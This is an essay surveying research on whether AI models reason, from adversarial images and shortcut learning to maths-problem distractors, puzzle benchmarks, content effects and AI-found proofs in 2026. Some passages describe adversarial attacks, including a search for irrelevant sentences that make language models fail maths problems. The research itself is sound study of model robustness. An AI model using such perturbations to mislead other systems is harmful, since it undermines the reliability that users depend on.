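In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels of photographs so slightly that a person would not notice, and AlexNet then labelled a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. A picture made to fool one network often fooled others, even when those networks had different layers or had learned from different photographs.

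A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy showed how to make an adversarial example in a single step. Training changes the weights to lower the loss L. They left the weights alone and changed the pixel values x to raise it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Every value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. Suppose a unit receives all 150,528 of AlexNet's input numbers and has weights of about 0.01 in size. If each number moves by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about one shade in 256), always in the direction that raises the unit's sum, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by only 0.01 or 0.02. In Goodfellow's best-known example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 58% confidence, and after the change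 it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. He and his co-authors concluded that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a row of false fronts that looks real only from the usual route.

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a weakness that did not require such precise tampering. They made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, AlexNet 43%, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, only 22%. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its share of shape answers to 81%, so its preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Google's ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer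 from 2023, reached 87%.

Geirhos and colleagues later described texture as one of many shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the right answer in training and ordinary tests but aren't what the network is meant to learn. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail to recognise one on a beach. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to identify the hospital, with the help of a metal marker that staff put in the corner of the scan. Identifying the hospital helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

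These networks also made different mistakes from people. If two observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they will both be right or both be wrong on some pictures by chance alone. In 2020, Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann measured the agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

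Two observers who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 90%, κ is about 0.69. Different networks agreed strongly with each other, but they agreed with people little more than they would have by chance.

Adversarial examples can sometimes fool people too, though. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people choose the wrong label more often. A glance that short leaves time for little more than one pass through the visual system, so it is a fairer comparison with a network that gets only one forward pass.

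### Losing five kiwis

Language models can also go wrong after a change that should not matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on school maths problems with an added clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally did not help.

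This resembles an adversarial example. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues searched for sentences that would make a model get any maths problem wrong. One of them, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They found these sentences by attacking DeepSeek-V3, and the sentences also worked on the reasoning model R1, much as Szegedy's pictures, made to fool one network, had also fooled others.

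Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the kiwi error to pattern matching. In the training data, a mention of a smaller number of items usually calls for subtraction, so the model subtracts. That is plausible, but children do something similar. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told pupils aged about seven to nine that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 pupils, 76 used the numbers to calculate an age. They had learned that every number in a maths lesson is there for a reason, which is a shortcut in Geirhos's sense. We would say these children weren't thinking about the captain, but few of us would conclude that they couldn't reason.

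The rest of *GSM-Symbolic* is less convincing than the kiwis. The researchers turned 100 problems from a popular test, GSM8K, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. This gave them 50 sets of 100 problems, on which they tested 25 models. The gap between a model's best and worst set was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, which they took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any problem, whatever the names and numbers. Its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of

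√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this kind of statistical objection in 2025. Chance does not so easily explain another result. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the new versions, probably because some of the originals had been in the training data. For GPT-4o, the difference was negligible.

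Accuracy also fell as problems grew longer. For example, a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute costs $36. If the price drops to $0.50 after ten minutes, the call costs $31, and if it drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. A 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. Each added clause lowered accuracy by more than the one before. If a model had a fixed chance of making an error at each step, each added clause would have lowered accuracy by slightly less than the one before. The later clauses may be harder, however, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that one more clause does not always mean one more step.

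### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) also uses Goodfellow's image of a Potemkin village, and tests whether models can apply concepts they can explain. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said that it did not.

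They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find out. To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition x as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

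if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. For judging whether something was an example, the researchers report a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. With two possible answers, that means the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time.

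All this assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and the researchers checked this only by looking at examples of the models' failures and judging that people would not make them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes a counterexample from a 2013 experiment by Lupyan. People who could state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often took 798 for an odd number, and some of those who got it right still insisted that 798 was "less even" than 400. If people can define "even" and misapply it, a definition is not a keystone for that concept, and a model that does the same is failing in a way that people do too. People still seem much less likely to contradict themselves about a rhyme within a minute or so.

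Newer models may do this less. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge their own work in a separate conversation. On a scale from 0 (fully consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But when the models graded answers to questions they had written, o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o's did.

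### Moving discs and crossing rivers

The best-known case against reasoning models comes from puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

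*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this puzzle and three others, because puzzles can be made larger without changing their rules. On the smallest puzzles, the versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model that don't write a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle.

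A quick reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which, according to Lawsen, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. It raises three objections:

- In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one.
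- Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 or 13 discs. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they did not want to make the answer too long.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. A list of the moves would have had 32,767 entries. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

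Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs from a revised version of their paper, but kept their conclusion. The limit on output length cannot explain most of the failures, as Lawsen accepts, because the models failed with eight or nine discs and usually made their first wrong move long before the end. The river crossing with three pairs needs only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four.

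A constant error rate per token explains some of this but not all. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. Ten discs require roughly 10,000 tokens, so the chance of getting them all right is about 37% if p is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% if p is 0.999. If p is 0.999, we would expect the first mistake after about 100 moves, regardless of the number of discs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve. The size of the puzzle seems to have affected how the model approached it, as well as how many chances it had to make a mistake.

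The failure is also hard to blame on the network's design. We can solve the Tower of Hanoi by repeatedly moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and then making the only legal move that leaves it in place. A transformer can track where each disc is by using attention to look up that disc's latest move in the list. So a transformer that writes out its moves could in principle handle many more discs than these models did, but training had not given them weights that did so reliably.

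People dispute what the short program shows. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to a student who would rather use software than do an integral by hand, and the program is so common on the web that a model could have retrieved it. But most people who understand the puzzle would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves. A correct program is evidence that a model has the general rule, while a correct list is evidence that it can follow the rule for a long time. Failing the river crossing is stronger evidence against the models because the solution is short. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger versions because these are rare on the web. If so, the models depended on familiar examples rather than on the rules they were given.

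All these models are now old. Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem, but he gave no test results and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. Kambhampati thinks newer models have only moved the limit further out, and unevenly. Leading models score near zero on the hardest state-tracking lists, which fits his view, though those lists are much longer than the puzzles Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed.

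### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can also get the right answer by a shortcut, which its score won't reveal. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When they gave the grids to models as text, with numbers for the colours, the best models matched people's accuracy. But the models' rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, and captured the intended idea less often.

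When the models received the puzzles as pictures, their accuracy dropped sharply, but many of the rules they wrote were still right, even though they failed to apply them. Accuracy therefore underestimated the models' ability to find the rules in pictures, after overestimating it in the other format. The written rules are also imperfect evidence, because a model may not accurately describe the method it used.

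Stronger models still performed unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got a perfect score on the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Problems for young children often depend on pictures, so some of the gap may come from misreading images rather than bad reasoning. Still, a child who could solve every AIME problem would find the younger children's contest easy. A 2026 model that can prove new theorems will probably count the kiwis correctly, but we should test this directly rather than infer it from the theorems.

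### Cards, beer and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists knew long before language models that people's reasoning depends on content. In Peter Wason's selection task from the 1960s, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right.

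In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox used the same task with a different rule, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of the four cards showed a person's drink or age. About three-quarters of participants correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person. The logical form was the same, so we would not expect such a difference if people reasoned with a built-in rule that worked equally well on any content.

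Belief has a similar effect. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from the premises. The table shows how often people accepted them:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted an invalid argument for a believable conclusion more often than a valid argument for an unbelievable one. But they also accepted more valid than invalid arguments, whether or not the conclusion was believable. So they were responding to the form of the argument, and their beliefs interfered with that response or added to it.

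In *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave several language models both kinds of task and some simpler inferences. Like people, the models did better when the content supported the logic and worse when it conflicted. They also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. The effect of content matches the interference with GPT-2's syllogism circuit.

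### A stew on the table

Most people rarely do formal logic, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, so the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both people and models still tended to choose "warmer". People were right 71% of the time on average.

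Small changes in a question's content made a large difference to people's answers. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, the painting is still north of him, but people got this right less often than when the question was about a distant city. They were also about twice as likely to think a table was wet after an empty teapot was knocked over as after an empty jar was. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder, but less than 1% gave that answer when it was stew.

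The models had trouble with the same kinds of problems as people. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the problems into 11 categories and asked about either the outcome or the cause, which made 22 groups. Across these groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Google's Gemma-4-12b preferred the right ending. Gemma was the model that matched people best, so this figure overstates how closely language models in general match them, but the other models showed similar patterns. People and models matched less closely on individual problems within a group.

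Carelessness does not explain people's mistakes. When a second group of 70 people later looked again at the problems they had got wrong, they tended to make the same mistakes and even to justify them. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore don't think we can dismiss these mistakes as errors of performance by people who have the underlying abstract competence.

Next, they looked for the parts of Gemma-4-12b responsible. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed the answer, for instance by replacing "north" with "south", and three that did not, for instance by replacing the painting with a mountain. They patched activity from each variant into one attention head at a time. They counted a head as sensitive to abstract structure if patching from the answer-changing variants changed the output more, and as sensitive to content if patching from the other variants did.

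The model had both content-sensitive and abstract heads. The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's answers better, and the model quickly became less like people as those heads were switched off. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The results were similar in other models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

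### Thought built from patterns

In 1986, David Rumelhart, one of the developers of backpropagation, and colleagues argued that people are good at matching patterns and bad at formal logic, and that we manage things like arithmetic by writing them down. Few people can multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but on paper they can break the problem into steps they recognise at a glance, such as 7 × 3, and write down each result for later use. The political scientist Howard Margolis likewise thought that cognition was "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues" (quoted by Studdiford and Lupyan). If this is right, people use recognition to reason much as a language model does when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

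How much pattern matching can achieve depends on how abstract the patterns are. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the meaningful words in a text with random nonsense but kept the word order, endings such as "-ing", and small words such as "the" and "if". They asked models to translate the result into English. For example, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair".

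One of the researchers' texts was a sports story from the day of the test, so it could not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as a football player's 88 receptions for 884 yards, and it also recovered a one-year deal for $12 million. But it got the teams wrong and turned years of mediocrity into years of steady growth. In another test, OpenAI's o3 translated a post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. It got the general idea right but many of the details wrong. After the researchers put the word "Netherlands" back, its only substantial mistake was writing about beef instead of pork.

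These are selected examples, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had not yet published the full results. Even so, the examples make "it only matches patterns" a much weaker objection. The model that subtracts small kiwis responds to a familiar phrase. The model that translates nonsense has almost no familiar phrases to respond to, so it must use the relations between words. Both match patterns in a broad sense, but the translation still works when nearly every meaningful word is gone, whereas AlexNet often failed when an image's texture changed.

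### Do shared errors show a shared process?

When a language model makes the same mistake as a person, it may have reasoned in the same way, or it may have picked up the mistake from the human-written text it learned from. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) trace models' human-like biases to three causes: the training text, feedback from biased people, and the design of the transformer. For example, attention that can only use earlier tokens may make a model sensitive to the order of information. People are also sensitive to order, but probably for a different reason.

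The models still predicted people's accuracy after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were and the probability GPT-2 assigned to them. This rules out the simplest kind of copying, but a model could also copy a general tendency in what people write rather than a particular sentence. For example, people who write about a stew and a stove usually mean that someone is heating the stew.

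The participants may have had that in mind too. Guessing between two possible endings would give a score of 50%, so a score below 1% suggests that nearly everyone understood the question differently from the researchers. Participants could reasonably assume that someone who turns on a stove near a stew is about to heat it, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. When people and models fill in the same missing step, it shows that they share some knowledge of kitchens, but not that they reason the same way.

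The experiment with attention heads has a weakness too. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than the abstract ones, and switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more. Damage to an early layer affects all the layers after it, so the model may have become less like people partly because it was working less well. The same experiment can't be done on people, so the evidence about mechanism covers only the models.

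Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of a shared process, while different errors are fairly good evidence of different processes, as they were for the image classifiers. Language models also err differently from people. Song and colleagues report that earlier information interferes with a model's recall of later updates much more than it does with a person's. An irrelevant remark about sleeping cats can also double a model's mistakes in algebra, which it would not do to most people's.

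But people reason even though irrelevant content changes their answers, so the same kind of error does not prove that a model is not reasoning. This holds even if models and people make the error for different reasons. The comparison with people defends models only against errors that people also make, and it is not evidence that models reason.

The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment were more accurate than people and less like them. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 87%, largely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internals of these models. They suspect that the models match patterns better rather than more abstractly, but the results could also mean that the models rely more on general procedures.

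There is some evidence that training for reasoning makes models follow logical form more closely. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments where textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. One example is: 2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. In textbook logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the argument is valid, but most people would reject it. The four reasoning models, all with downloadable weights, accepted nearly every argument of this form, whatever it was about.

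Ordinary models that wrote out their steps often stayed closer to everyday judgement than reasoning models did, in some cases even when both came from the same base model. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still followed textbook logic about as often as everyday judgement. The reasoning models applied a rule about "if" to a case where hardly anyone uses the word that way. This is almost the reverse of the stew mistake, in which people let what they know about stews override the wording of the problem.

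## What do AI's new mathematical proofs show about reasoning?

Training for reasoning has had its most striking results in mathematics. The tests described so far used questions with known answers, so a model's training data might have contained those answers or something close to them. That is a much less plausible explanation for a model's success on a problem that nobody had solved.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

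The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school mathematicians. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof took three days to solve three of the problems, after people had translated the questions into formal mathematics. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and reached the gold-medal standard. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

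AI models soon began to solve open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for nearly 80 years. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how closely the number of primes follows a formula, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The disproof means that some spaces match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if we may stretch and crumple them, but not if the matching has to be smooth.

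djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, only a few years after people mocked them for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

### Points one unit apart

The unit distance proof is the best of these to examine closely, because people can read it and the model found it alone. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since each point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

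Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, noticed that a grid does better if we count a longer distance. Because 1² + 2² = 5, we can travel a distance of √5 from any grid point by going one step across and two up, or two across and one up, and so on in eight directions. That gives about 4n pairs. The distance √65 has 16 directions, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and gives about 8n. We then shrink the whole grid until the chosen distance equals one. With the best distance for each size of grid, this produces about

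n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent falls toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement, so that the exponent always comes back to 1 in the end.

The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ stays fixed. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid still gives far more pairs for any number of points that we could actually draw. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows indefinitely, and the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than the grid because the grid's δ shrinks.

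The construction treats each grid point as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first by the second gives 3/5 + 4/5 i, which lies exactly one unit from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. The primes 13 and 17 also split. For each prime we can choose which factor goes on top, so every extra prime doubles the number of one-unit moves. It also makes the denominator larger, which requires a finer grid with more points. Since each new prime is larger than the last, each doubling requires a larger increase in the number of points, and the exponent falls back toward 1.

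The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Mathematicians can extend the numbers a + bi by adding further numbers, such as the square roots of 5 and 13. In a suitable larger system, a prime splits into many pairs of factors, and each pair offers a choice. With f pairs there are 2^f combinations. The number of points in the arrangement also grows exponentially with f, so the ratio

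log(moves from each point) / log(number of points)

no longer has to fall to zero. This ratio is roughly δ.

The construction could fail because some combinations of factors do not correspond to an actual number in the system, or because the numbers in a larger system may be spread too thinly. The proof therefore needs ever larger systems in which both problems stay limited. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build endless towers of such systems. A number in one of them has f coordinates, each of which is a point in the plane. The proof takes all the numbers in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives the arrangement of points.

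### What was new in the proof

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version with their comments. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the ingredients to earlier work. Number theorists had used the towers for decades to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had counted combinations of factors in a similar way for a different purpose. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about points in the plane.

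Sawin explains that people had not tried this because copying Erdős's construction in any one larger number system gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using many number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "very scary" because so many quantities change at once. The model's version was also more complicated than necessary, because it used several primes and Sawin noticed that one is enough.

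Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits (yes-or-no choices), and an expert then needs time t to complete the proof, the difficulty is about

2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k combinations. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. The next would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the total is fairly short, even though the first hint is worth more than one bit because hardly anyone expected it. (By the usual formula, −log₂ p, it would be worth about 4.3 bits to someone who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false.) He guesses that the 2010 solution of a sister problem, by Larry Guth and Nets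 Katz, would need many more hints, because it used surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. That seems plausible, but it would still mean that the model did as well as a group of leading number theorists who already knew to look for a counterexample.

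### Nothing to look up

The model had no existing proof to retrieve, and most earlier writing on the problem assumed that Erdős was right. A model that followed that writing would have tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and reports that the model spent most of it trying to construct a counterexample. It went through ideas from many areas fairly quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the decisive one. At one point it wrote that the best arrangements might need enormous number systems, and that this might be a source of counterexamples rather than a nuisance.

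Nobody could have hinted at the answer either. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He stopped when the questioner's posture changed, so he could answer only if someone present knew the answer. Such hints can't explain the solution of an open problem, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. They are a slightly more plausible explanation for the result in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), because the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false when a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, arrived at the same central approach in 15 rounds of work.

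Interpolation is harder to rule out than retrieval, because what qualifies as interpolation depends on what we count as similar, and many steps of the proof resemble steps in the number theory literature. But interpolation works best where a nearly right answer is good enough, and blending two valid arguments usually doesn't produce another valid one.

A chain of thought may not match what the model did, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition. A proof also avoids this problem, because a reader can check that each line follows from the ones before it, whatever happened inside the model. Checking the proof doesn't show how the model found it, and nobody has traced the circuits involved. The model could have used many local rules, as Othello-GPT did to track its board, but on a much larger scale. Even so, those rules would have to work together on a combination of ideas that nobody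 had written down, which is fairly strong evidence for procedures that are not tied to particular content.

### Rewards, old ideas and proof checkers

Sceptics point out that developers can check mathematics, so they can train a model by rewarding correct answers. This probably explains why models improved faster in mathematics than in most subjects, but it does not show what the models learned. The rewards could favour memorised tricks or general methods, and only general methods would help much with a problem unlike the earlier ones. Proofs can also be hard to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems on which it is difficult to tell whether a proof is correct without expert review.

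A second reply is that the models recombine known ideas. OpenAI's Bubeck largely agrees about the unit distance proof. He said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* credits the model mainly with assuming that Erdős was wrong and with persisting. Before the October results, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided AI's successes into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

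But recombining known techniques requires reasoning. If a mathematician knows 1,000 techniques and a proof uses four of them in order, there are 10¹² possible sequences, and nearly all are useless. Finding the proof requires recognising which techniques fit and adapting them so that each supplies what the next one needs. Human mathematicians work this way too. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. He found one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, although the problems seemed to him as far apart as possible, and he called both solutions deeply creative.

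Recombination also describes some of the later results better than others. It fits one of the two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which follows a programme that Kim Morrison helped to develop (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). It fits less well with the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the conjecture that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward such a proof for much of her career. Her husband quotes her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), where she describes the code at the centre of the proof as completely new and bizarre, and calls it "some alien craziness".

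*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%, and describes most of the results as general proofs. In May, Gowers had been relieved that the model found a counterexample rather than a proof, since a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He also bet that solutions much harder to explain away would come soon, and they came within five months.

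The third reply is that the credit belongs partly to other programs or to people. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search through possible proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google's 2025 Olympiad system explored several solutions in parallel, and its developers had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The resulting proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers was more than 250,000 pages long. The hypothesis is proved,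 but we cannot tell from this case how much of the reasoning was the model's and how much was Alpöge's.

The unit distance proof shows a model reasoning without a separate system to direct its search. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues report that it produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people used another OpenAI system afterwards only to improve the presentation. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results also came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model still searched a great deal for the unit distance proof, but it did so in its own chain of thought, where it had to judge for itself which attempts were worth continuing, much as mathematicians do with a notepad.

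People did select the successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 October results, a rate of roughly 9%, and Leech and colleagues mention that the company had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Wood warns that a published success doesn't show the wrong proofs that came before it. A model's best results are therefore a poor measure of its reliability. But selection doesn't explain the successes, because people can only select correct proofs if the model has produced some.

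Outside tools don't explain the unit distance proof. Training with rewards explains where the model's skill came from, which suggests that the skill may be weaker where nobody can check the answers. Much of the material in the proof was old, but that doesn't explain how the model put it together.

### A protein has no premises

We can credit a system with discoveries without saying that it reasons, as with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding a single shape used to take biologists months or years of experiments. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence, typically to within about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Jumper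 and colleagues used the word "reasoning" for the way one part of the network combines spatial and evolutionary information, but few people took this to mean that AlphaFold thinks.

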